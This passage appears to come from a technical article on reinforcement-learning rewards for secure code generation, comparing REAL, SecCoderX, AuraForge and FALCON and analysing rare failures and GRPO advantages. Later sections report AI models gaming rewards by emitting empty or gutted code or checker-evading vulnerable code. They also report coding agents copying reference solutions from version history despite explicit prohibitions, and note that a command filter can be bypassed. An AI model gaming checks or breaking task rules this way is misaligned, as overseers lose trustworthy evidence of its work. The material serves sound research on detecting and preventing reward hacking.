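These experiments used open-weight models with between 3 and 35 billion parameters. The companies behind the strongest production models have disclosed little about whether they do anything similar. They have published no detailed account of how much of their reinforcement learning includes security tests, which types of flaw those tests cover, or how they weigh a vulnerability against a failed feature.

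The closest published method is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024 and Liu and colleagues used as the basis for PurpCode. It teaches a model written safety rules, then trains it with reinforcement learning to apply them. But OpenAI presented it for safety in general, not for flaws in ordinary programs, and performance on one is a poor predictor of performance on the other. In the PurpCode comparison, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 gave safe answers to more than 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. When the same models wrote code for CyberSecEval, CodeGuru found no vulnerabilities in 64.5% of o4-mini's answers and 67.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

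The lack of disclosure also makes it hard to tell whether security training caused the rise in SusVibes scores during the summer of 2026. In SecureVibe, a modest amount of security training improved a much weaker model without harming its general coding ability. That result makes the explanation technically plausible but doesn't show what Anthropic or OpenAI did.

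## Where the security reward comes from and how models exploit it

GRPO and PPO need only a numerical reward for each rollout, and they make high-scoring code more probable whether or not the score is correct. For security, researchers have taken this reward from static analysers, language models trained to recognise vulnerabilities, and attacks run against the finished program. These sources differ in the resources they need and the mistakes they make. Mistakes matter more in training than in a one-off review because a model that produces thousands of rollouts will eventually produce some that score well for the wrong reason, and training then makes similar code more likely.

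### Static analysis with unit tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, score each program with a static analyser and a set of functional tests. Their method is called REAL, and its reward is a weighted average:

```text
r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function
```

r_quality is 1 if the analyser finds no flaw and 0 otherwise, and r_function is the share of functional tests the program passes. The two parts count equally, so α is 0.5. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

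Suppose `find_user` has four functional tests, one of which looks up a name that isn't in the table and expects an empty result. The parameterised version passes all four tests and the analysis, so it scores 1. The version that pastes the name into the query passes all four tests but fails the analysis, so it scores 0.5. The function that always returns an empty list passes the analysis but only one test, so it scores 0.625, which is higher than the working but vulnerable version.

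Yao and colleagues built their own analyser because they found CodeQL ineffective on their tasks. It covers 18 CWE types, needs only the source code and takes little compute. They designed it to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible, accepting more false alarms, and argue that this pushes the model towards code that is easier to reason about. Its typical errors come from the heuristics it uses to check whether a program has cleaned an input properly.

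They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO and tested them on two sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 164 test tasks covering many types of flaw, and SafeSQL has 85 about database queries. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Clean" is the share of programs in which the analyser found no flaw, and "both" is the share that also passed all functional tests.

| Training | SecCodePLT+ functional | SecCodePLT+ clean | SecCodePLT+ both | SafeSQL functional | SafeSQL clean | SafeSQL both |
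|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Demonstrations | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| Functional reward only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Security reward only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both rewards | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

When the reward came only from functional tests (third row), the share of clean SafeSQL programs fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. For the smaller models, it fell from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%. Compagna had suggested that models write insecure code because their training feedback is mostly about whether code works, and this experiment varies that feedback directly. Training for function alone made security much worse on these database tasks, but on SecCodePLT+ the larger model's clean share fell by only about 4 points, so the size of the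 effect depends heavily on the tasks.

Yao and colleagues also looked at how the smallest model's code changed during training on SafeSQL. In one example, the model first pasted user input into the query and used AND where the task required OR. Later it used placeholders but still had the logic wrong, and it got both right only at the end. The security reward levelled off before the functional one, probably because placeholders work for nearly every query.

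The main weakness of these results is that the same analyser provided the training reward and scored the evaluation. Yao and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a security reward from executable safety tests, and it reached only 31.7% on SecCodePLT+, compared with 61.6% with the analyser's reward. This comparison may favour the analyser's reward, because the analyser scored both models but only one had been trained on its feedback.

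*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) also used a static-analysis reward and gave partial credit for partly functional code. In its small evaluation, the analyser reported no security issues, so the model could not learn anything from the security part of the reward. A static-analysis reward is useful only on tasks where the model makes mistakes that the analyser can detect.

### A model trained to find vulnerabilities

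A language model can judge types of flaw that nobody has written a rule for, and can read code fragments that do not compile. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model as a judge and uses its judgments as the reward. The method, SecCoderX, uses collections of known vulnerabilities both to create the coding tasks and to train the judge.

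These collections contain real vulnerable functions with their CWE types, but not the requests that led programmers to write them. To create such requests, the researchers showed each function to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked what kinds of projects might contain similar code. For example, a function that pastes values into a query could belong to a login service, an administration page or a reporting tool. For each project, the researchers picked one of five programming languages at random, and the model wrote a coding task likely to lead to the same flaw. This produced 24,000 vulnerability-inducing prompts covering 24 CWE types.

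The judge is a version of Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 37,000 labelled examples, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1 that describes what the code does, lists possible flaws and checks each one. They then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. While the code model trains, the judge receives a program and the CWE type that the program's task was designed to trigger. For `find_user`, it only has to decide whether the code allows SQL injection. This narrower question makes the judge more accurate, but a program that avoids SQL injection and leaks passwords can still get the full security reward.

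On four collections of vulnerable and secure code, an average of 59% of the programs the judge flagged were vulnerable (its precision), and it flagged an average of 81% of the vulnerable programs (its recall). Given 100 vulnerable and 100 secure programs, a judge with these rates would flag 81 of the vulnerable ones and about 56 of the secure ones. Without the CWE type, precision fell to 54% and recall to 79%.

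That would be a poor record for a human reviewer, but the test is hard. Two of the collections come from SVEN and ProSec, whose vulnerable and repaired programs can differ by only a few tokens. GPT-4.1 did no better, with 59% precision and 76% recall. A reward that is often wrong can still be useful. In the example, the judge passes 44% of secure programs and only 19% of vulnerable ones, so secure code gets a higher reward on average, and the model can learn from that difference over many rollouts. The judge's errors are a more serious problem when few programs are vulnerable.

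Another reason to train a small judge was that it takes less compute to run. Training can require up to 1.2 million verdicts, with ten rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data. Wu and colleagues found that static analysers were slower and less accurate than their judge on comparable hardware.

### The SecCoderX reward

The researchers had no functional tests for their 24,000 prompts, and considered model judges of functionality either too expensive or too unreliable. They instead compare each rollout with the program that the untrained model wrote for the same task. They assume that a secure version should have about the same length and structure as the original, with perhaps a few more lines for a check. The reward has four parts and an interaction term:

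```text
r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

r_fmt = 1 if the code is in a properly marked code block, otherwise 0

r_vul = 2 if the judge finds no flaw of the given type, otherwise 0

r_len =  1    if the line count changed by between −30% and +50%
      = −0.5  if it fell by 30% to 50%
      = −2    otherwise
```

The remaining part, r_ast, measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring variable names. A syntax tree is a compiler's representation of a program's structure. The table gives the reward for three properly formatted programs.

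| Program | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, similar length, syntax similarity 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 | 7.6 |
| The insecure original | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
| Empty, judged secure, syntax similarity 0 | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 | −3 |

The multiplication discourages empty code. If the reward only added its parts, the empty program would score 1, just one point below the insecure original, and a small change in the weights could rank it above the original. With the interaction term, a program that the judge labels secure loses points if it is far too short. Training therefore favours repairing the original program over deleting it.

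The length rule can also penalize a good repair. Adding a three-line permission check to a five-line function makes it 60% longer, which is over the limit. With a syntax similarity of 0.8, the repaired function scores −6.2, while leaving the flaw in place scores 2. The reward also doesn't measure whether the code works. A safe `find_user` that searches the email column instead of the name column has almost the same structure as the correct one and would score about as well.

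Wu and colleagues report an effective safety rate, which resembles the joint pass rate but gives partial credit for partly functional code. Each task contributes the program's functionality score if the program is secure, and zero otherwise. The table shows the rate before and after training.

| Model | CyberSecEval | CWEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0% → 25.8% | 19.0% → 18.1% | 20.0% → 21.9% |
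| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5% → 29.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% | 28.4% → 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0% → 37.3% | 32.9% → 34.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% |

The average improvement of about 10% reported in the paper is relative, and the absolute gains are between 2.0 and 3.5 points. The gains are less consistent on CWEval, which runs the programs, than on CyberSecEval, where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged functionality and static rules checked security. CodeLlama-7B got slightly worse on CWEval. The method avoided the usual loss of general skill, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first-attempt scores on two ordinary programming tests rose by 2.9 and 2.5 points.

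When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without the judge's reward, its average rate was 33.2%, less than a point above the untrained model, so most of the gain came from the judge. Removing the length term lowered the rate by 2.3 points, while the format term made no useful difference. Removing the syntax term lowered functionality by 5.6 points but made more programs secure, and the combined rate rose by 0.5 points. There is therefore little reason to compare syntax trees if the goal is code that is both functional and secure, though a developer who cares more about functionality might keep the term.

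### Tests that check what an attack achieves

Running an attack against code gives more direct evidence of its security than judging the source code, but a badly written test can still reject good solutions. If a test requires some detail of the maintainer's original patch, rewarding a model for passing it would train the model to copy that patch.

AuraForge, by Wang and colleagues, generates tests that check for the effect of an attack. One AI agent, without access to the project's code, reads public information about a vulnerability and describes what an attacker could gain, what must never happen, where an attacker can send input and which attacks might work. It also lists details on which correct solutions may differ, such as the wording of an error message. It does not list possible defences, because naming one could steer the tests towards it.

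A second agent then works in the vulnerable version of the project and writes tests that try each attack. It can apply the historical repair to check that the tests pass on repaired code. The researchers run the tests on both versions in fresh environments and keep them only if at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one.

In one case, NocoBase, a platform for building applications without programming, pasted record keys into an SQL query, much as the unsafe `find_user` pastes a name. An attacker could choose a key that attached a second query and read another table. The maintainers' test intercepted the call to the database and checked that the SQL text exactly matched what their own fix produces. Four solutions written by coding agents prevented the attack in other ways, three of them by letting a database library build the query, but all four failed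 this test. All four passed the AuraForge test, which put a secret in another table, created a record with a malicious key and checked whether the secret came back.

On the same programs, human-written tests rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, while AuraForge's tests rejected 2.8% and caught about as many of the vulnerable ones. Half of AuraForge's wrong rejections came from time and memory limits in three tasks about overloading a server. Most of the vulnerabilities it missed came from tests that had no way to detect the flaw, often because they replaced the vulnerable component with a fake one. For example, a test that replaces the part of a program that follows web redirects can't detect an attack that depends on redirects.

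These tests need a working copy of each project and an agent that can write tests for it, so each task takes much more work to prepare than a prompt for a static analyser. Wang and colleagues built 679 tasks from 344 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. SecCoderX has about 35 times as many prompts, but none comes with a test.

Wang and colleagues used the tests to select demonstrations and left reinforcement learning to future work. They had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned the small Qwen3.5-4B on the attempts that passed both functional and security tests. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3.5-4B on attempts selected with human-written tests.

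| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | SusVibes functional | SusVibes joint | JavaScript/TypeScript functional | JavaScript/TypeScript joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Selected with human-written tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Selected with AuraForge tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Training with AuraForge's tests raised the joint pass rate by an average of 6.2 points across the two benchmarks, compared with 4.4 points for human-written tests. The difference is two more secure solutions out of 186 on SusVibes and two more out of 82 on the other benchmark. AuraForge's collection also has more tasks (679 compared with 431), so the extra gain may come from more examples rather than better tests. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to train on the same tasks and change only the tests.

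### Rewards from observed violations

A security test normally contains an attack and the expected result. When a language model writes both, it can choose a good attack and still get the expected result wrong. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks in a system called FALCON.

In FALCON, a model writes only the attack, as a short script called a probe. The system runs the probe and records the program's inputs, outputs, errors and sensitive operations. A separate verifier then checks that record for a violation. For `find_user`, a probe might pass in `' OR '1'='1`. The verifier reports SQL injection if that text appears inside the recorded SQL query, but not if it was passed as a separate parameter.

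FALCON's verifier first looks for memory errors and similar crashes, then applies 21 hand-written rules associated with 33 CWE types. A language model can judge cases that the rules leave undecided. A probe might mislead the verifier by defining its own vulnerable `find_user` and attacking that, or by reading a secret file itself and then reporting a leak. FALCON rejects such probes, and discards evidence unless the record shows that the program under test caused it. These checks removed 11.4% of 24,515 probes in FALCON's experiments on SusVibes.

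Le and colleagues measured how well the verifier judges behaviour by running the known attacks from CWEval and comparing several judges on the same cases.

| Judge and what it examines | Vulnerable cases flagged | Secure cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, source code | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2, source code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2, record of the run | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| FALCON's fixed rules, record of the run | 97.4% | 2.3% |

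GPT-5.2 made far fewer mistakes when it was shown what the program had done. Using it to judge source code cost about 14 times as much as FALCON's full verifier, which consults a model only for undecided cases. But this comparison started from attacks that the benchmark's designers had already found. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 both wrote the code and attacked it. FALCON reported a violation in 20% of CWEval tasks with one probe per task and in 40% with 10 to 20 probes. With GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, as the attacker, the rate never exceeded 17%. FALCON may therefore report no violation in insecure code because the attacker was too weak to find one.

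### Six rewards compared under the same conditions

Le and colleagues then compared FALCON with other security rewards in the most informative experiment so far on where the security reward should come from. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO on 655 SecCodePLT+ tasks. Half of the reward was always the share of functional tests passed. The researchers varied only the security half and kept the other training settings the same.

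The experiment compared six rewards: REAL's static analyser, SecCodePRM (a learned model that scores code security), FALCON, and the three possible pairs of these, with the two scores in each pair averaged. Each version was trained three times, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the joint pass rate on 164 held-out tasks, measured by the benchmark's own functional and safety tests, which none of the rewards used.

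| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

FALCON alone beat REAL by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 11.6 for the larger one, or about 17 and 19 tasks. Combining REAL with SecCodePRM, both of which are based on source code, did not help, but adding either one to FALCON did. This suggests that each still provides useful information when an executed attack corrects some of its mistakes. It is unclear which combination is best, because REAL worked better with FALCON for the 3-billion-parameter model and SecCodePRM worked better for the other.

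The training curves provide further evidence. Every model's reward rose steadily, but with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on the held-out tests eventually began to fall while its reward kept rising.

This also casts some doubt on the earlier REAL results. Yao and colleagues reported that 60.4% of their 3-billion-parameter model's SecCodePLT+ programs were both functional and clean, while Le and colleagues measured 38.8% with executed tests. The difference in marking explains at most part of this gap, because the two groups also used different training algorithms and settings.

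FALCON did well even though Le and colleagues had simplified it for training. Writing new probes at every step would have taken a lot of computation, so Qwen3-8B wrote a fixed set for each task in advance, based on the untrained model's solutions. They also left out the model judge. A program lost the security reward only if a fixed rule detected a violation, and kept it even if no probe had reached the target function. They accepted missed flaws because they feared that repeated false alarms would make the model write overly defensive code that worked less well. Yao and colleagues had done the opposite with their analyser, accepting false alarms to avoid missing flaws.

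The comparison still calls for some caution because it comes from the FALCON paper itself, and the training and held-out tasks come from the same collection. The held-out tests also execute the code, as FALCON does, so they may favour a reward based on the same kind of evidence. That is a smaller problem than marking a model with its own reward, and executed attacks are closer to what users care about, but it would be valuable to repeat the comparison independently with other tasks.

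### How training exploits a reward

A model exploits its reward when training raises its score through behaviour the developers did not want, which researchers usually call reward hacking. The model does not need to plan a deception, because a few accidental high scores are enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

The simplest way for a model to exploit a security reward is to remove the functionality along with the flaw. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing their analyser, and it learned to produce empty code or comments. PurpCode had already reported a model that learned to answer without code. The exploit is harder to notice when the model removes only some of the functionality. In the REAL experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the security reward alone produced many clean programs, but only 34% of its SecCodePLT+ answers worked.

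The best remedy is to run functional tests on the same program as the security check, and to give broken code a low score even if it looks secure. SecureVibe does this with its negative reward. When a task has no tests, SecCoderX's comparison of length and structure is a substitute, but it stops the model only from deleting code, not from changing what the code does.

A model can also learn to write code that passes the checker but is still vulnerable. For example, an analyser might track `name` through `find_user` but stop tracking it when the program stores the finished query in an object and another function sends that query to the database. The vulnerable program then gets the same reward as one that uses a parameterised query. Training reinforces both and discourages the obviously vulnerable version, which a human reviewer would have spotted immediately.

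The falling held-out scores with REAL and SecCodePRM fit this pattern, though they don't show what changed in the code. Le and colleagues found that a checker's score and the hidden-test score can also diverge without any training. They had GPT-5.4-mini repair its CWEval programs over five rounds, using feedback from one of four checkers. When a model judged the source code, the share of programs it called secure rose by 16 points, but the joint pass rate on hidden tests did not improve. When a model wrote complete security tests with expected results, the pass rate on those tests rose by 12 points, but the hidden score fell by almost 2. CodeQL's feedback raised the hidden score by 7 points, and FALCON's raised it by 25, from 61.3% to 86.6%.

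Tests that run an attack can also be exploited if the attack is too narrow. The error-monitoring service Sentry once let an attacker link a new login to someone else's account. The maintainers' test for the fix tried the attack only from a logged-out browser. Four agent solutions in the AuraForge study checked that someone was logged in, but not that this person owned the account. All four passed, although any other logged-in user could still take over the account. The agents had not seen the test, so they didn't exploit it deliberately, but reinforcement learning with this test would have rewarded the incomplete check as much as a correct one.

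Several precautions make this less likely. Tests can try the same attack through different inputs and as different users, as AuraForge's did for Sentry. Developers can combine rewards that make different kinds of mistakes, although not every combination works, since REAL and SecCodePRM did not help each other. Le and colleagues suggest writing new probes during training so that a model cannot adapt to a fixed set. Above all, developers need tests that never contribute to the reward, because otherwise they cannot tell when the reward has stopped reflecting security.

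### Finding the answer instead of writing it

Coding agents can also get a perfect score by finding the reference solution and copying it. The copied code is functional and secure, so no check of the code can distinguish it from code the model wrote itself. Rewarding this during training would reinforce searching for stored answers without teaching the model anything about preventing SQL injection.

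Wang and colleagues measured how often agents on SusVibes retrieve the original implementation when they have access to the project's history and the internet. Across 5,174 runs by 26 combinations of agent and model, agents retrieved it in 16% of runs, even though the instructions explicitly prohibited looking it up. One model did so in up to 40% of its runs. These were evaluation runs, so the behaviour existed before anyone rewarded it on these tasks. The figures depend partly on a language model's judgement, because an automatic search flagged about a quarter of the runs and a model was then used to check whether the agent had obtained the solution in each one.

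Most of these agents looked through the project's version history. Hiding the commits that contained the solution was not enough, because other commits held earlier or later versions of the same feature. AuraForge therefore deletes the whole history and presents the project as a single commit.

Agents also found copies of the solution elsewhere on the machine, some even in the Python installation that ran the agent itself. The builders of a test environment usually start from the repaired project, so that everything installs correctly, and remove the feature afterwards. This can leave behind installed packages and compiled files from the repaired version. AuraForge searches every file in the environment for the missing code, removes the copies, and confirms that the tests still work. If it can't remove a copy without breaking the tests, it excludes the task.

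While an agent works, AuraForge also blocks commands that download code or packages. It adds the security tests only afterwards, in a new environment, and discards any changes the agent made to files that the tests use. The agent therefore can't read or alter the security tests. The command filter is probably the weakest of these protections, since a program can open a network connection without using a blocked command. Cutting off network access entirely would be safer where a task permits it.

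## Why rare severe failures are hard to measure and to learn from

Even a reward that no model can exploit has little effect on a failure that almost never happens during training. Suppose a code model leaves a severe vulnerability in 1 of every 10,000 functions. A programmer who accepts 50 functions a week would receive a vulnerable one about every four years, and could reasonably think the model is safe. A company that accepts 10,000 functions would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of receiving at least one vulnerable function, and users who together accept a million would receive about 100.

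Not all of the 100 would lead to harm, since some of that code never goes into use and reviewers will catch some of the flaws. But a model's failures can resemble each other. If it writes the same faulty path check for many customers, an attacker who finds the flaw in one product can try it on the others.

### Expected loss

To compare frequent small flaws with rare severe ones, a developer can estimate the expected loss per function:

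```text
expected loss = Σ p_k · s_k
```

Here p_k is the probability that a function contains a flaw of type k, and s_k is the average harm such a flaw causes, including cases where nobody exploits it. The table applies the formula to three invented models. A minor flaw causes 1 unit of harm on average, and a severe one causes 10,000.

| Model | Minor flaws | Severe flaws | Secure functions | Expected loss per function |
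|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | none | 95% | 0.05 |
| B | 4.99% | 0.01% | 95% | 1.05 |
| C | 0.99% | 0.01% | 99% | 1.01 |

Models A and B have the same pass rate, but B's expected loss is 21 times as high. Model C has the best pass rate but does about 20 times as much harm as A. A benchmark would probably not reveal these differences. Model B has a 1.8% chance of producing at least one severe flaw on 186 tasks, the size of SusVibes, and the score would count that flaw the same as a minor one.

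The result depends heavily on the figure of 10,000. If a severe flaw caused only 100 units of harm, B's expected loss would be 0.06, hardly more than A's. Nobody can measure such harms precisely, which is a fair objection to the whole calculation. But a developer who uses the plain pass rate also makes an assumption about severity: that every flaw is equally bad, which is almost certainly wrong.

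### How many tests a near-zero claim needs

If each function fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. After a flawless result, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would have made such a result only 5% likely:

```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n     (since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p)
```

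The table gives this bound for several numbers of tests, using an exact calculation where the approximation is rough. The count of injection tasks comes from Wang and colleagues' breakdown of SusVibes in *SecureVibe*.

| Tests, all passed | Example of a test set this size | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Injection tasks in SusVibes | 19% |
| 85 | SafeSQL | 3.5% |
| 186 | All of SusVibes | 1.6% |
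| 392 | BaxBench | 0.76% |
| 30,000 | None of the benchmarks described so far | 0.01% |

Yao and colleagues' analyser detected no flaws in the 85 SafeSQL programs their best model wrote. Even if the analyser made no mistakes, that result is compatible with the model writing a flawed program one time in 29.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. AuraForge built 679 tasks with executable security tests, and a developer would need about 44 times as many to reach 30,000.

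The 3/n rule also assumes that the tasks are independent, that they represent real use, and that the check never misses a failure. BaxBench's tasks are not independent, because its 392 tasks are 28 scenarios repeated in 14 programming frameworks. A model that forgets a permission check in one scenario may forget it in all 14 versions. In the extreme case where the versions always succeed or fail together, BaxBench amounts to 28 tests, and a perfect score would only put the failure rate below about 10%. Running each task three times, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a more accurate score on those tasks but does not make up for having so few distinct scenarios.

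Researchers also choose benchmark tasks in which models or programmers tend to make mistakes, so the bound can be too pessimistic for ordinary requests. If only 1 in 100 real requests involved the dangers that BaxBench tests, a failure rate of 0.76% on its tasks would mean failures in 0.0076% of all requests. But to use this argument, a developer would have to measure how often each danger arises in real use and include every kind of danger that can lead to a severe failure. The most important failures may come from a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

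If the check catches only a share c of failures, the bound becomes 3/(c · n). If c is 81%, a developer would need 37,000 tests instead of 30,000, which is a manageable increase. But a check that catches 81% of failures on average can still miss every flaw of some types. For those types, c is zero, and no number of passed tests gives a bound.

### How seldom training samples the failure

Reinforcement learning has a similar sampling problem. If each rollout fails with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this is 0.8% when the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and 0.08% when it is 1 in 10,000.

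If the other rollouts are all equally good, all eight rollouts in more than 99% of the groups get the same reward. GRPO gives every rollout in such a group an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The standard deviation is also zero, so the training software has to skip the group or add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Wang and colleagues keep a group only if its rewards differ and at least one is positive. A group with seven secure programs and one severe failure meets both conditions, but at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting 100 such groups would require sampling about 12,500 groups, or 100,000 rollouts.

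Other ways of saving computation can remove the relevant tasks altogether. PurpCode leaves tasks with a pass rate above 70% out of training, which is sensible when the aim is to raise the average score. But this rule would also exclude a task on which the model fails only once in 1,000 attempts, even if that failure is severe.

A long training run includes some rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts would appear about 120 times in the 1.2 million rollouts that Wu and colleagues may have needed. If these failures were spread evenly over the 24 CWE types in the prompts, the run would include about five examples of each type, among hundreds of thousands of rollouts that differ for other reasons.

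The incentive to eliminate rare failures is also small. If secure code gets a reward of 1 and vulnerable code gets 0, eliminating a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts raises the average reward by 0.001, the same as solving one more ordinary task in 1,000. GRPO's formula cancels most of the effect of making the penalty for severe failures much larger.

### How GRPO cancels severity

Take a group in which seven programs are secure and earn 0, while one has a severe flaw and earns −c:

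```text
mean = −c / 8

std = √7 · c / 8

advantage of the failure = (−c + c/8) / (√7 · c/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

advantage of each success = (c/8) / (√7 · c/8) = 1/√7 ≈ +0.38
```

The penalty c appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 whether c is 1 or 100. If each was the only failure in its group, a login page that reveals which usernames exist would change the model as much as one that lets an attacker take over the server. No set of rewards can give a rollout in a group of eight an advantage above 2.65 or below −2.65.

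Severity still has some influence when a group contains several kinds of failure, but the effect can be perverse. Suppose six programs are secure, one has a minor flaw with a penalty of 1, and one has a severe flaw. If the severe flaw's penalty is also 1, both flawed programs have an advantage of −1.73. If it is 100, the severe flaw gets −2.65, but the minor flaw gets +0.35, almost as much as the +0.38 for secure code. The large penalty lowers the group's average so much that the program with the minor flaw scores above it, and training treats that program as a success.

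The rewards in published methods often don't reflect severity, so GRPO has no severity differences to cancel. SecureVibe and SecCoderX, for example, treat all vulnerabilities alike in their rewards. Quan and colleagues set larger penalties for more severe flaws, but they used PPO rather than GRPO.

### Ways to restore it

The simplest change is to drop the division and use the reward minus the group's average. This restores the difference between penalties: in the group with seven successes, the failure's advantage would be −0.875 for a penalty of 1 and −87.5 for a penalty of 100. But with the larger penalty, each of the seven secure programs would get +12.5, which would also strengthen their accidental choices. Training would be noisier too, because most updates would contain no severe failure, and a single one would dominate a few of the others. Dropping the division also wouldn't fix the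 problem with the minor flaw in the mixed group, which comes from subtracting the average.

A penalty 100 times as large would not move the model 100 times as far, because Wang and colleagues use Adam, a common optimisation algorithm that scales each change to the model relative to the size of recent changes. A severe failure can change the direction of an update, but Adam limits how much it can increase the update's size. GRPO's clip limits the change further.

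The division also gives extra weight to rare failures when GRPO samples them. With a penalty of 1, it roughly triples the lone failure's advantage, from −0.875 to −2.65. In a group of four successes and four failures, it only doubles the advantages, from 0.5 to 1 in size. Dropping the division without also raising the penalties for severe flaws would therefore make the problem worse.

Two alternatives control the scale better. A developer could divide by one number for the whole batch instead of one per group, so that a group with a severe failure still has larger advantages than a group with a minor one. Or the developer could keep GRPO's formula and multiply the resulting advantages by a weight for each task, say 1 for a script that formats dates and 5 for a login page. The weight needs to reflect what could go wrong in the task, which is easier to estimate beforehand than the severity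 of every flaw a model might write.

Resampling achieves something similar by drawing dangerous tasks more often. If login pages appear five times as often, the model gets five times as many chances to fail on them and learn from the failure. But each group of eight still has only a 0.8% chance of containing the failure. Training could also reuse failures from earlier rounds, but the model changes in the meantime, so an old rollout may contain a mistake the model no longer makes, and the rollout's recorded probabilities go out of date. None of these methods helps with a failure that never appears, so researchers also search for failures deliberately and use objectives that emphasise the worst outcomes.

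### Why most alarms are false when flaws are rare

A developer could also run a detector over a very large number of generated programs and keep the ones it flags. Whether this works depends on how often the detector flags secure code. Wu and colleagues' judge had a recall of 81% and a precision of 59%. If half of the test programs were vulnerable, these two figures determine the false-positive rate, the share of secure programs that it flagged:

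```text
false-positive rate = recall · (1 − precision) / precision

                    = 0.812 · 0.406 / 0.594 ≈ 56%
```

Wu and colleagues do not give the proportion of vulnerable programs in their four test collections, but the split is probably even. Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *R2Vul* how they balanced one of the collections. A detector that flagged every Java function in it was right 50% of the time, as expected for a balanced set. Two others, SVEN and ProSec, pair vulnerable programs with their repaired versions. The fourth, PrimeVul, is only about 3% vulnerable overall, but it includes a large subset of such pairs, and the 870 functions that Wu and colleagues tested on are few enough to have come from that subset.

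If the judge examined 10,000 programs, of which 100 (1%) were vulnerable, it would flag 81 of those and about 5,500 of the 9,900 secure ones. Only 1.5% of the flagged programs would be vulnerable, with a range of 1.0% to 2.6% across the four collections. This result depends little on the assumption that the test programs were evenly split between vulnerable and secure. If only a third of them had been vulnerable, the false-positive rate would be 28%, and still only 3% of the flagged programs in this example would be vulnerable.

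Weyssow and colleagues observed the same effect when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities and tested it on Java functions. As they added secure functions to the test set, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 85% on the balanced set to 39% with ten secure functions for every vulnerable one. The precision and recall from the balanced set imply a score of about 43% at that ratio, so the added secure functions explain nearly all of the drop.

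The table shows what share of alarms would be true for Wu and colleagues' judge and for FALCON's fixed rules. FALCON's rules flagged 97.4% of vulnerable cases and 2.3% of secure ones. FALCON's figures are optimistic because it was given known attacks.

| Share of programs that are vulnerable | True alarms, Wu and colleagues' judge | True alarms, FALCON's fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 97% |
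| 10% | 14% | 82% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.4% |

If 1 program in 10,000 is vulnerable, even FALCON's rules would raise more than 200 false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of vulnerable code, here 0.01%. Showing that a detector is this accurate requires testing it on another 30,000 or so secure programs without a false alarm. The labels also have to be nearly perfect, because a correct alarm looks false if the vulnerable program was labeled secure.

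Common measures of detectors hide this problem. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset, points out that a detector can score high accuracy by calling everything secure. On PrimeVul's test set, that would be right 97.3% of the time. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 97.0% after being trained on PrimeVul.

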